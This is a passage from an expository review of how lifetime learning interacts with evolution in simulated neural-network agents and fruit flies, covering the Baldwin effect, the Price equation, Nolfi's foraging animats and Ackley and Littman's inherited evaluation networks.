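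The rule works because how two individuals divide the offspring depends only on the ratio of their fitnesses. Without learning, that ratio is 8 to 5, or 1.6. Learning multiplies it by $g(8)/g(5)$, which is less than 1 for one learner and more than 1 for the other. Paenke and colleagues extend the argument by induction from two individuals to a population of any size.

Because scores are compared as ratios, an equal bonus for everyone slows evolution down, as Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff showed in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure* (2006). If learning added exactly three points to everyone's score, the two genotypes' scores would rise from 5 and 8 to 8 and 11. The gap would still be three points, but the ratio would fall from 1.6 to about 1.4.

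The proof holds only if reproduction is proportional to fitness, mutation has no preferred direction, and both the gain and the fitness without learning change steadily in one direction across the population. It covers only one generation at a time. Hinton and Nowlan's model comes close enough to meeting these conditions for Paenke and colleagues to apply the rule after a small reformulation. Individuals without the good network all score 1 if they can't learn, so their gain is their expected score with learning, which rises steeply as the number of ?s falls.

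The pair A and B breaks one of the conditions, because A is closer to a solution but has the lower score at birth. The arithmetic for two genotypes still holds if quality means closeness to a solution. A gains 4 and B gains 1, so learning shifts selection towards A. This reverses the direction of selection, which is a bigger change than speeding it up. Keesing and Stork drew the pair to explain their idea and didn't measure how often selection reversed in their runs, so we can't tell from the simulation how much of the improvement came from reversals.

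### What selection receives from training

A network's training may involve hundreds of weight changes, of which selection gets only the final score. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, sets this out with an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970:

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

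The left side is the change in the population's average starting point from one generation to the next. On the right, $\theta$ is an individual's starting point and $w$ is its fitness divided by the population average. The covariance measures how closely higher fitness goes with higher $\theta$. The last term is the fitness-weighted average difference between a parent's starting point and the one it passes on.

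In what Frank calls nonheritable learning, fitness $w$ depends on the state after learning, while $\theta$ is still the state before learning. For the learner that can move up to 3 units from anywhere, the fitnesses 8 and 10 become relative fitnesses of 8/9 and 10/9. Their covariance with the starting points 5 and 8 is 0.17, which matches the movement in the table. The last term contains only mutation, which averages zero. If offspring inherited the learned state instead, as in Lamarckian inheritance, the last term would be 2.44, and nearly all the change would come from copying what the parents had learned.

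The covariance also equals the slope of fitness against starting point times the variance of the starting points. Within a generation, learning can change the slope but not the variance. After 500 presentations, every network in Keesing and Stork's population has a relative fitness of 1, so the slope is zero and the starting weights change only by mutation and chance.

A network can score well after training because it was nearly right at birth or because its weights were easy to train. The equation includes any feature of a starting point that goes with a higher score after training, so it doesn't require the inherited parameters to evolve to encode a better learning process, although Frank writes that they do under nonheritable learning. Keesing and Stork gave every generation the same five letters and every network the same learning rule. Performance at birth rose in their experiment but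 not in a 2025 neural-network study.

### Random amounts of training

Every network gets 20 presentations, so selection depends only on whether a network can learn a letter within that limit. A network that needs 5 presentations has no advantage over one that needs 15, because both succeed. A network that needs more than 20 fails, whether it needs 21 or 100.

Keesing and Stork's other scheme gave each network a random number of presentations from 0 to 40, with the same average of 20. If every whole number in that range is equally likely, the three networks learn the letter in 88%, 63% and 27% of lives, so all the differences between them now affect selection. At every stage of the simulation, this scheme gave higher scores at birth than uniform training did.

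The random numbers have much the same effect as the penalty for learning on the number line, which gave an advantage to genotypes that started nearer the target. Mayley points out that wasted time and early mistakes don't count against individuals if the experimenter scores them only after they have finished learning. Keesing and Stork used this procedure, but scores at birth still rose. The limit of 20 presentations seems to have penalized slow learning instead, for as long as some networks failed to finish in time.

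Scoring individuals throughout their lives should have a similar effect, as Keesing and Stork note. A network stopped at a random moment has the same expected score as a network scored at every moment and averaged. The 2006 analysis by Paenke and colleagues shows how much this can change. If everyone's learning curve has the same shape, the gain over a whole life is

$$G(x) = 1 + c\,\big(g(x) - 1\big)$$

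where $c$ is the share of the final improvement that an individual has, on average, over its life. If learning proceeds at a steady pace, $c$ is one half. Genotypes 5 and 8 then score 6.5 and 9, a 38% advantage for the 8. Its advantage is 25% when scoring waits until the end, and 60% when nobody learns. Lifetime scoring therefore weakens the hiding effect without removing it, and where learning speeds evolution up, it weakens that too.

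This makes the success of the random scheme a little harder to explain, because uniform training was already speeding evolution up. Part of the explanation is probably that the pass mark no longer separated networks once most of them could reach it. Better starting weights may also have produced earlier improvement, so the learning curves differed in shape. Paenke and colleagues simulated such a case. Learning tripled every individual's final fitness, which on its own does not change the speed of evolution, but evolution sped up when better genotypes improved earlier in life and slowed down when they improved later.

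Even when fitness is averaged over a lifetime, learning can weaken selection on the starting point if the weakest individuals learn quickly enough. In a model of insects adapting to a new host plant, the biologist Daniel Papaj scored each insect on its average behaviour over its life, on a scale where 1 is ideal. With one of his settings, an insect born at 0.5 would be 71% fitter than one born at 0.25 if neither could learn. With learning, its advantage is less than 1% (both figures are calculated from the formulas that Paenke and colleagues give). Papaj concluded that learning slows evolution, the opposite of Hinton and Nowlan's conclusion.

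### Both directions in one population

The same learner can speed evolution up at one stage and slow it down at another. Red'ko (2014), in *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution*, used genotypes of 100 binary symbols, with a single correct string and a fitness of

$$f = e^{-\rho} + 10^{-6}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of wrong symbols after learning. The small constant stands for random influences. Each individual has two rounds of trial and error, and each round corrects about half of its wrong symbols.

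A random genotype has about 50 wrong symbols. Without learning, its fitness is almost exactly the constant, and a genotype with 46 wrong symbols does no better. Evolution without learning made no progress in Red'ko's runs. Learning reduces the number of wrong symbols from 50 to about 12.5 and from 46 to about 11.5, which makes the individual that started with 46 more than twice as fit as the other (by arithmetic).

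Near the answer, the effect reverses. If neither learns, a perfect genotype is about 55 times as fit as one with four wrong symbols. If learning corrects three of the four, the advantage shrinks to 2.7. Red'ko also tried a penalty for learning that multiplies fitness by $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the number of symbols that learning changed, and reports that it can speed up evolution considerably. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty multiplies the fitness of the individual that corrected three symbols by $e^{-3}$, which restores almost all of the original difference. *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) also reports that learning can either speed up or slow down evolution among simulated foragers in a cyclical environment, depending on how the experimenters configured the learning algorithm.

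Paenke and colleagues tested how well the gain function predicts such a change of direction. In their simulation of 100 individuals, the gain rose until the genotype reached 0.14 and fell after that. The learners' lead over a population without learning was greatest in generation 159, but their average genotype did not reach 0.14 until generation 184. By then the two populations were at different places on the fitness curve. The gain function compares populations that start from the same place, so its predictions over many generations are only approximate.

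Experiments with fruit flies have also shown effects in both directions. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies choose between pineapple and orange for laying their eggs, and bred only from the eggs on one fruit. For some populations, they first added a bitter chemical to the other fruit for a few hours so that the flies could learn to avoid it. After 23 generations, they measured the flies' inborn preference.

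| Fruit whose eggs they kept | Preference at the start | After 23 generations without learning | After 23 generations with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple but slowed the evolution of a preference for orange. Paenke, Kawecki and colleagues suggest that learning helps most when the innate preference is intermediate, because flies that strongly prefer the wrong fruit rarely try the right one, and flies that already prefer the right one have little left to learn. As the innate preference for the right fruit strengthened, the gain from learning would then rise over the range where the pineapple flies began and fall over the range where the orange flies began.

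A simulation with a gain curve of that shape produced the same pattern. But the researchers chose the shape because of the fly results, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible, and they accept that there may be others. The two fruits may differ in more than the starting preference, since even without learning, the preference for orange rose by 14 points and the preference for pineapple by only 6.

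## Selected to find food, trained to predict

Keesing and Stork used the same task for training and selection, naming letters correctly. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi (1994), in *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, used different tasks. They selected simulated animals for finding food but trained them only to predict where the nearest food would be after their next move. The trained animals evolved to collect more food on average than untrained ones. They also got better at collecting it during their lives, although they weren't trained to do so. Researchers argued about why for the rest of the decade, and the tests they devised were more informative than the original result.

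### One network, two tasks

The animals, called animats, live on a 10-by-10 grid of squares with food scattered over it. An animat eats food by stepping on its square, and its fitness is the number of pieces it eats in a life of 5,000 actions.

Each animat has a network with four inputs, seven hidden units and four outputs. Two inputs give the angle and distance of the nearest food. The other two encode the action the animat is about to take: turn left, turn right, step forward or stay still. Two outputs choose the action after that, and the other two predict the angle and distance of the nearest food once the animat has taken the action encoded in the inputs. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes the network in detail.

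The animat then acts, and its sensors provide the reading it should have predicted. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network with hidden units, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The error doesn't depend on eating, so an animat that walks away from food and correctly predicts that the food will be further off makes no error.

Training changes the 28 weights from the inputs to the hidden units and the 14 from the hidden units to the predictions. The 14 weights from the hidden units to the action outputs change only by mutation. Prediction training can therefore affect how an animat moves only through the 28 weights that both tasks share. These counts leave out any bias terms.

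The population has 100 animats. The 20 that eat the most each leave five copies of their starting weights, not their trained weights, so inheritance is Baldwinian. The program then adds a random amount between −1 and 1 to five weights in each copy. A control population evolves in the same way but without training.

### Foraging improves, on average

Over ten runs, the learners ate more on average than the control population, and the difference was statistically significant from generation 25 on. However, the best animats did no better with learning than without it, and any explanation has to account for both results.

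Only after the first few generations were animats better at foraging after some training than at birth. The experimenters divided each life into 20 periods, and the animats foraged best within the first few, then got slightly worse towards the end. The same training had not improved foraging in the first animats, whose weights had not yet been shaped by selection.

Although the networks were not selected for prediction, later generations also learned to predict better from the same experience than the first generation did, despite predicting no better at birth.

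### The first explanation: a starting point that training improves

Nolfi and colleagues explain the results by what they call dynamic correlation. Suppose two animats forage equally well at birth. Training changes each animat's weights to reduce prediction error, and these changes happen to improve foraging in the first animat but not in the second. The first eats more over its life and leaves more offspring, so starting points from which learning to predict also improves foraging gradually become more common.

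In symbols, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the rate of foraging $F$ by about

$$\Delta F \approx -\eta\,\nabla F(w)\cdot\nabla E(w)$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $E$ is the prediction error, and each $\nabla$ is the direction of steepest increase. Foraging improves when the direction that lowers the error also has a component that raises $F$. The product involves only the 28 shared weights, since each of the others affects either $F$ or $E$ but not both. (The formula treats foraging as changing smoothly with the weights, which is only roughly true here.)

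Selection can alter this product without altering how an animat forages at birth. Backpropagation computes the change to each shared weight by multiplying the prediction errors by the weights that connect the shared weight's hidden unit to the prediction outputs. An animat also inherits the initial values of those 14 output weights. They have no effect in the control population, but in a learner they determine the direction in which each error changes the shared weights, so selection can shape how the animat responds to training.

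Hinton and Nowlan's model could not show whether learning would still help if the learned task differed from the one selection rewarded. Nolfi and colleagues' result suggests that it can, provided selection has had time to find suitable starting points. Nolfi and Floreano add that the effect also appeared when the two tasks were clearly unrelated.

### Harvey's explanation: recovery from mutation

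Inman Harvey, who had studied the persistent question marks in Hinton and Nowlan's model, thought that the learning task might not matter. Selection in this experiment is very strong. Each chosen parent leaves five copies, so one animat's descendants could make up the whole population after three generations. Most animats are then near-copies of a single good forager, each with a few weights changed by mutation. Harvey suggested that training moves those weights part of the way back to their original values.

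Training a neural network on one task can repair its performance on another. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that a network which imperfectly remembers one set of associations usually recalls them better after training on a new, unrelated set. They attribute this to the network's large number of weights.

The argument is geometric. Let A be the weights of the good forager, B those of a mutated copy, and C the weights that prediction training moves towards. Suppose that foraging gets worse with distance from A. As the mutant moves from B towards C, it initially gets closer to A if the angle at B between the directions to A and C is less than 90 degrees. At least half of all possible mutations meet this condition when there are two weights, and many more do when there are many weights. If C is five times as far from A as B is, the calculated share is 56% with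 two weights and 92% with fifty.

But a mutant may get only slightly closer to A. With the same distances, a mutant displaced at right angles to the direction of C closes only about 2% of its distance from A before it starts to move away again. Recovery can matter much only if either the mutations are large or C is nearby, and training also stops in time.

Harvey, in *Is There Another New Factor in Evolution?* (1997), reproduced the higher average without any network. Each genotype was a list $G$ of 50 numbers. Learning moved it a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards a target $L$, and selection scored how close the result came to an unrelated target $E$:

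$$G' = G + \delta\,(L - G)$$

The formula actually contains something of both explanations. Selection should favour the starting point that learning carries exactly to $E$, and this lies a little beyond $E$, on the side away from $L$. If a mutation shifts a child's start from there by $m$, the child ends up at

$$G' = E + (1-\delta)\,m$$

With $\delta$ at 0.1, learning removes a tenth of the displacement. An individual without mutations reaches $E$ with or without learning, so learning improves the average score but not the best one, as in the food experiment. The average improves because learning reduces the effect of mutations, as Harvey says. The improvement also depends on selection having adjusted the starting point to the learning, as Nolfi and colleagues would expect.

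### Training animats whose ancestors never learned

Harvey made a prediction that could distinguish between the two accounts. He wrote that if a good forager had acquired its weights by some other method, "one should expect similar responses after weight perturbations." Training should then help a mutated animat even if its ancestors had never learned to predict.

In *How learning and evolution interact*, Nolfi (1999) replied with new data and maintained that only an interaction between learning and evolution could explain the effect. In the test, as Nolfi and Floreano describe it, mutated animats from a population that had evolved without learning were allowed to learn to predict for the first time, and their foraging became significantly worse.

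Nolfi and Floreano conclude that learners settle on the side of A away from C, rather than on A itself, so that training carries them towards A and they spend most of their lives close to it. Selection should have the same effect in Harvey's list of numbers.

The test is strong evidence against the idea that prediction training repairs any good forager. A weaker version of Harvey's idea could still be true, in which training undoes part of each mutation once a lineage has adapted to being trained. Testing that version required mutating animats from both populations and measuring the damage with training on and off.

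### The re-examination of 2000

Carse and Oreland rebuilt the simulation for *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2000 Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference. They ran it 20 times for 50 generations under each condition. Learning again raised the average score but not the best score.

They then took the best animat from the last generation of every run and tested it with and without prediction training. They also made and tested 2,000 mutants of each. The table gives the average number of pieces of food eaten in a lifetime.

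| How the best animats evolved | Unmutated, no training | Unmutated, with training | Mutants, no training | Mutants, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without learning | 674 | 242 | 351 | 192 |
| With learning | 490 | 646 | 315 | 406 |

The top row confirms Nolfi's test. After training, animats that evolved without it eat 64% less food, and their mutants eat 45% less, whereas Harvey expected the mutants to eat more. In the bottom row, the learners eat 32% more after the same training. They had evolved starting points from which learning to predict makes them better foragers.

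In another test, Carse and Oreland took mutants of the learners and had them predict the angle to the food anticlockwise instead of clockwise. The new target contains the same information and is just as relevant to finding food, but training on it made the mutants forage worse. The inherited weights leading to the prediction outputs are probably the reason. Measuring the angle the other way reverses the sign of many errors, so the same inherited weights now push the shared weights in the wrong direction. A population that evolved with the anticlockwise target from the beginning should do just as well as the original one, because it needs only the opposite signs on the weights into that output. If so, the clockwise target was more useful only because selection had fitted the starting weights to it.

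Dynamic correlation still doesn't explain why the average score rose but the best score didn't. In each generation, the 20 parents scored almost the same in the two populations. The children are exact copies of their parents until the program mutates them, so the trained population's advantage must arise at mutation. This fits the table, where mutation reduces the untrained population's food by 48% and the trained population's by 37%.

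Harvey's weaker version would explain this if training repaired some of the damage during life. The learners' mutants should then lose less with training than without it, but they lose 37% with training and 36% without (calculated from the table). These percentages are a rough guide, because foraging need not fall in proportion to distance from the best weights. Still, they suggest that the learners' starting weights withstand mutation better even before training.

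### Why learners might withstand mutation

Carse and Oreland tentatively attribute the sturdiness to how the network chooses an action. Its two action outputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the program rounds each to 0 or 1. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 mean "turn left", while 0.49 and 0.51 mean "turn right", so a tiny change in the weights can reverse what an animat does.

Without training, an animat whose outputs are often near the 0.5 threshold can do very well, because its weights never change during its life. Selection can't distinguish it from an animat with outputs safely near 0 or 1, even though its children are much more likely to be harmed by mutation. Training keeps changing the weights, so an animat near the threshold is likely to make mistakes in its own lifetime and leave fewer offspring. Parisi and Nolfi had a similar idea in 1996, when they wrote that learning allows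 evolution "to look into the future". Training moves an animat through sets of weights near the ones it was born with, and mutation gives its offspring weights that are also near them.

The evidence fits this account but doesn't establish it. Carse and Oreland added up how far the action outputs were from 0.5 over a whole life. The total averaged 2,375 for the best learners and 2,094 for the best non-learners, or about 0.24 and 0.21 per output, where the maximum is 0.5. The difference is statistically significant but not large. Non-learners that operated further from the threshold lost much less to mutation (a correlation of −0.89). The correlation was weaker among learners (−0.60).

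However, they measured the learners during training, so some of the extra distance might come from training rather than selection. The obvious experiment would be to remove the rounding and see whether the higher average disappears.

### A less able forager at birth

The learners foraged worse at birth than animats that had evolved without learning. Without training, they ate 490 pieces of food, compared with 674 for the other animats. This is the opposite of genetic assimilation. Keesing and Stork's networks performed better at birth when their ancestors had been trained, but here every generation needed training to restore part of its foraging ability.

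Nolfi and Floreano offer two reasons why the skill does not become inborn. First, the animats learn so quickly that they lose little food by having to learn, so being born with the skill would help them little. Second, mutation and backpropagation change weights in very different ways, so a set of weights that is a few training steps away may require prohibitively many mutations.

Another, simpler reason is probably that an animat can't switch its training off. Hinton and Nowlan's learners stopped learning once they succeeded, but prediction training continues as long as there is any prediction error, however well the animat forages. An animat born with the best weights for foraging would soon lose them, as the fall from 674 to 242 shows, so being born with the complete skill is no advantage under this training.

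### A continuous world

The higher average may not hold in a different set-up. *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, a student report by Nayak and Fox, describes a similar experiment in which simulated wheeled robots collected pucks in a round arena. The robots' networks also had feedback connections and more sensors, and training again taught them only to predict what they would sense next. Over 50 generations, the learners collected no more pucks on average than the non-learners, and the non-learners collected more in the last ten generations.

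The students ran each condition only once, with 20 robots, and a software fault kept interrupting the simulation. They suggest that the original explanation may not apply in a continuous environment, but they changed too much at once to know whether continuity was responsible. Carse and Oreland's account would predict a null result because the robots' motor settings were real numbers, but one run per condition is weak support for it.

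Even in this experiment, the best robot from each population did much better under the condition in which it had evolved, with or without training, and did badly under the other. The same pattern appears in Nolfi's test and in Carse and Oreland's table, so it is better supported than the claim that learning raises average fitness.

In Carse and Oreland's runs, both populations had the same architecture, training rule and training signal, and only their inherited weights differed. The signal helped one population to forage and ruined the other's foraging, so nobody could have worked out its effect from the signal alone. The signal also did not have to resemble the goal of selection to serve it. Because the experimenters had fixed the signal in advance, selection could act only on the starting weights, and it kept those from which this training happened to help. Other researchers have let evolution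 shape the signal too, by having networks generate their own.

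## Agents that inherit their own reward signal

Nolfi and colleagues chose the signal that trained their animats, but Ackley and Littman (1992) had already left that choice to selection. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, they asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Each of their agents inherits a network that rates how good its current situation is, and learns during its life to do whatever raises the rating. Nothing in the world corrects a bad rating, but agents whose ratings lead them to food and away from predators tend to live longer and leave more offspring.

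Kevin Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that Ackley was looking for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" and thought he had found it in death. An agent's death is evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't identify the action at fault. An inherited rating gives the agent feedback at every step, and selection only has to sort good ratings from bad ones.

An animal could learn what to value, but Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that something would have to guide that learning too, so at least one evaluation must be innate. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the programmers supplied that evaluation.

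### The world and the agents

The agents live on a 100-by-100 grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no code, so the details here come from the open-source reconstruction in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026).

An agent can store 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 with every move, so a full store lasts about 333 moves. Eating a plant restores up to 100 units and eating a corpse up to 50. Each collision with a wall or injury from a carnivore reduces an agent's health by a tenth of the maximum. An agent can hide from carnivores in a tree but can't move around while there. It dies when its energy or health runs out. It needs 60 units of energy to reproduce and uses 50 of them. An agent's fitness is the number of offspring it has, because no program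 ranks the agents or picks the parents.

Each agent has two single-layer networks with the same 28 inputs. For each of six kinds of object and each of the four directions, one input encodes how close the nearest object is, up to four squares away, which makes 24 inputs. The other four give the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant. The action network has two outputs, which together select one of the four directions. The evaluation network has one output, the rating.

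The genotype specifies the evaluation network's weights, which stay fixed during life, and the action network's initial weights, which learning changes. Offspring inherit the parent's genotype with mutations, so inheritance is Baldwinian. Lamarckian inheritance would instead copy the learned action weights into the genotype. Ackley and Littman tried Lamarckian inheritance in a separate experiment with about a million individuals, and Kelly reports that it found solutions almost twice as good on the complicated problems they tested. However, those individuals were candidate solutions to a set problem, so they didn't need goals of their own.

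### One step of learning

The agent rates its situation, moves, and rates the new situation. If the rating has risen, the learning algorithm makes the same action more likely in the situation the agent has just left. If the rating has fallen, it makes that action less likely. In essence, the reconstruction changes the action weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(E(x_t)-E(x_{t-1})\big)\,\nabla_{\theta}\ln\pi_{\theta}(a_{t-1}\mid x_{t-1})$$

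Here $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ are the inputs before and after the move, $E$ is the rating, $a_{t-1}$ is the action, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the action network gives it, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The update uses only the sign of the change in rating, so the size of an improvement doesn't matter.

The algorithm also repeats the change for each experience. After a success, it does so up to 20 times, stopping early if the network, whose choices are partly random, produces the successful action again. After a failure, it stops once the network produces a different action.

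Suppose the evaluation network has a positive weight on plants to the north, and there is a plant three squares north of the agent. In the reconstruction's coding, the input for plants to the north is 0.67. One step north raises it to 0.83 and the next raises it to 1. The rating rises each time, so the agent learns to walk north when there is a plant to the north. When the agent eats the plant, the input drops to 0 (unless another plant is in view in that direction), the rating falls, and the algorithm makes eating less likely. To prevent this, the evaluation network also needs a large enough positive weight on energy.

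None of the 28 inputs counts offspring, so the evaluation network can't represent fitness directly. It can only weight things that tend to go with fitness, such as plants and energy. Batali and Grundy object that this was fairly easy, because health and energy are the two quantities that determine which agents die and which reproduce. Ackley and Littman had in effect supplied part of the answer as an input, though selection still had to find how to weight it.

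### Survival with and without evolution

Ackley and Littman compared agents that evolved and learned with agents that only evolved, agents that only learned, agents with fixed random weights, and agents that moved at random. They found that populations that both evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticise them for reporting no measure of variation and no statistical test.

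In their reconstruction, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 populations of each kind and stopped every run at 2,000 steps. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Agents | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Populations still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed weights | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
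| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

The combination again does best, but its lead over learning alone is only 61 steps, or about 6%. With so many runs, chance is very unlikely to explain this lead (the calculated 95% interval is roughly 40 to 81 steps). Learning alone also outlasts evolution alone, as in the original experiment.

Learning helps even without evolution, which is surprising because those agents presumably have random evaluation networks, so many of them should learn harmful behavior. One possible explanation is that a population counts as alive until its last agent dies, so a few agents that happen to have sensible ratings may be enough to prolong the run.

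Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't explain why. The lack of learning can't be the whole reason, because agents with fixed weights didn't learn either and survived longer. The short runs gave selection little time to improve anything, but that shouldn't make evolution harmful. The way the reconstruction handles inheritance may be responsible. Since its programmers had to choose settings that Ackley and Littman never reported, the result is weak evidence about evolution alone in the original world.

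Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. Agents that used these rules and learned but did not evolve survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than network agents that both learned and evolved. Over 2,000 steps, switching from networks to rules therefore made more difference than adding evolution did.

### From learned to inborn

Ackley and Littman then took one well-adapted population and ran it for millions of steps, far beyond the original time limit. It flourished for a long time but eventually died out. They attribute its long survival to the Baldwin effect and its extinction to what they call shielding. Both explanations rest on this single population.

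The Baldwin effect appeared in how agents responded to plants. Early agents inherited an evaluation network that gave higher ratings near plants, but they had to learn to approach plants. In later generations, this tendency was increasingly inborn.

Ackley and Littman compared how well the population conserved its evaluation genes and its action genes at different times. They concluded that selection had first acted mainly on the evaluation genes and later on the action genes. Conservation indicates selection because mutation is equally likely to alter any gene, but agents with a damaged copy of a gene that matters leave fewer descendants. Such a gene therefore changes little over the generations, while one with no effect on survival or reproduction accumulates mutations freely.

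This is a reasonable but indirect way to find out what selection is doing when there is no fitness score. Well-conserved action genes suggest that newborns depended on them, but they don't show how well a newborn could forage with its learning switched off. A gene can also stay common because it happened to be in a very successful ancestor, as the ?s did in Harvey's runs of Hinton and Nowlan's model. Repeating the long run many times would show whether the shift from evaluation genes to action genes is typical.

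Nolfi's animats never reached this stage, probably because prediction training would have made even ideal inborn weights worse. In Ackley and Littman's world, an evaluation network that rewards approaching plants also reinforces an inborn habit of approaching them. An agent born with the habit therefore keeps it, and eats sooner than one that has to learn it.

### Shielding

Once agents behave well from birth, selection does less to keep their evaluation networks well adapted. Ackley and Littman call this shielding, because a well-adapted action network protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. It is the reverse of the hiding effect, because inborn behaviour hides differences in what individuals would learn to do.

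Good inborn behaviour is not enough by itself, though. Suppose the target on the number line is 10, fitness is again 10 minus the distance from it, and learning moves an agent part of the way towards the position its evaluation network rates highest. That position is 10 for a good network and 0 for a bad one.

| Agent's start | Share of the distance that learning covers | Fitness with good evaluation | Fitness with bad evaluation | Advantage of good evaluation |
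|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | half | 7.5 | 2.5 | 200% |
| 10 | half | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | a twentieth | 10 | 9.5 | 5% |

An agent born at the target still does twice as well with a good evaluation network if it learns as much as before. Selection on the evaluation network becomes weak only when the agent also learns less. That can happen if its inborn behaviour keeps it out of situations where a bad rating would do harm. For example, an agent that flees from carnivores at first sight spends little time near them, so if a mutation makes its evaluation network rate carnivores highly, it has few chances to learn to approach them.

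Carse and Oreland's animats had no such protection, since prediction training ruined the foraging of even the best animats that had evolved without it. Such protection therefore seems to require a learner that mostly leaves good behaviour unchanged or rarely meets the relevant situation.

Shielding can contribute to extinction because the evaluation network keeps operating after selection has stopped maintaining it. Mutations accumulate in its genes while the agents still behave well. If the ratings become bad enough, or the agents start to meet situations they used to avoid, learning begins to undo the inborn behaviour that had made the errors harmless. Selection would then favour good evaluation again, but only if some agents still had it. After a long period of drift there may be none left, and a shrinking population leaves little time for the right mutations to occur.

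This seems a plausible account of how a population could succeed for so long and then fail, and it fits Ackley and Littman's explanation. But nobody can tell from one extinction how often shielding has this result, and a small population in a world with predators might also die out through bad luck. The 2026 reconstruction can't settle the matter, because its runs end at 2,000 steps and the effects appeared over more than three million. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave the search for these effects to future work.

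Kelly gives another example, from the same kind of world, of individual success being a poor guide to a population's prospects. Ackley noticed that his evolved creatures were neglecting some resources, so he edited their genes by hand to make them use those resources. The edited creatures scored higher than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and he doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This is an anecdote without figures, but selection among individuals favours whatever leaves more offspring now. It does not act against a declining population or a decaying evaluation network until the decline or decay affects the individuals themselves.

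### Networks that teach themselves

An inherited rating indicates whether things are improving, but not which action would have been best. Nolfi and Parisi tried a more specific signal in 1993. Robinson and Bullinaria describe the design and test it again in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*. Besides its action outputs, each network has a set of teaching outputs that receive the same sensory inputs. Training adjusts the action weights to bring the action outputs closer to the teaching outputs. In a single-layer network, this works much like the rule that trained Keesing and Stork's letter networks, except that the correct answer comes from inside the network. The weights that produce the teaching outputs are inherited and stay fixed for life.

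Nolfi and Parisi reported that simulated foragers with this design did better than foragers whose weights never changed. The result is puzzling because a network that inherits the right answers could use them from birth. Williams and Bounds analysed a similar task in the same year and found that simple networks without self-teaching did better than more complex self-teaching networks.

In a single-layer network, the action weights and the teaching weights have the same form, so training stops once the two sets are equal. The genotype therefore specifies how the agent behaves at birth, how it will behave later, and how fast it changes from one to the other. Such self-teaching can help only if the best behaviour changes during life, or if experience can push the agent towards different behaviour in different worlds. Nolfi and Parisi created the second condition in 1997 by putting each simulated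 robot at random into one of two environments that called for different ways of searching. As on the number line with two targets, no single inborn behaviour was right in every life, and the self-teaching robots did better than robots with fixed weights.

Robinson and Bullinaria tested the first condition. Their agents live through 600-day years, with plenty of food in summer and none in winter. A full store of energy lasts 100 days, so an agent has to bury food in summer and return to it in winter. An agent's fitness is the number of days it survives, up to 5,000.

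When the agents could sense the season and their own energy, self-teaching made no significant difference in 20 evolutionary runs. Fixed networks had the right policy from birth. Robinson and Bullinaria then removed those two senses. An agent that found food now received the same inputs in summer and winter, so a fixed network had to treat the food the same way in both seasons. Fixed networks evolved to eat whatever they found and died after about 410 days. Self-teaching agents buried food early in life, switched once to eating it, and survived for about 450 days.

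They switched only once, as expected if their weights were moving from one policy to another. Robinson and Bullinaria then gave every weight its own inherited learning rate. The agents alternated between burying and eating, and many survived for the full 5,000 days, more than eight years. The mechanism differed between evolutionary runs, and the researchers did not work out the details. One clue is that selection had fixed some of the weights. If those weights can't move to match the teaching weights, the remaining weights may never produce the right outputs in every situation and so keep changing.

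An agent can end up behaving well even if its teaching outputs don't describe good behaviour. Batali and Grundy note that the outputs in Nolfi and Parisi's first experiment were unpredictable but still useful. In Robinson and Bullinaria's last experiment, the outputs varied rapidly throughout life, and selection kept their combined effect with the learning rates.

### How closely an evolved goal has to track fitness

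Batali and Grundy tested whether agents could evolve a good evaluation without being given inputs such as health and energy. They used three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. One rule gives the state that follows each action, and another gives the fitness value of each state. An agent's networks receive only the state's number in binary, with no indication of which features matter for fitness.

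In some of these worlds, but not others, learners did better than agents with purely innate behaviour, and their innate behaviour also improved over the generations. The outcome depended heavily on the world and on how Batali and Grundy built the agents. Where an evaluation system evolved successfully, it rated the consequences of actions fairly accurately.

The inherited reward signal also contained systematic errors that often improved the agents' behaviour. Batali and Grundy found that such distortions could exploit regularities in the world, make its important features easier to learn, or build in a strategy. For instance, wrongly rating a harmless state as bad can be useful if it keeps the agent on a path to better states.

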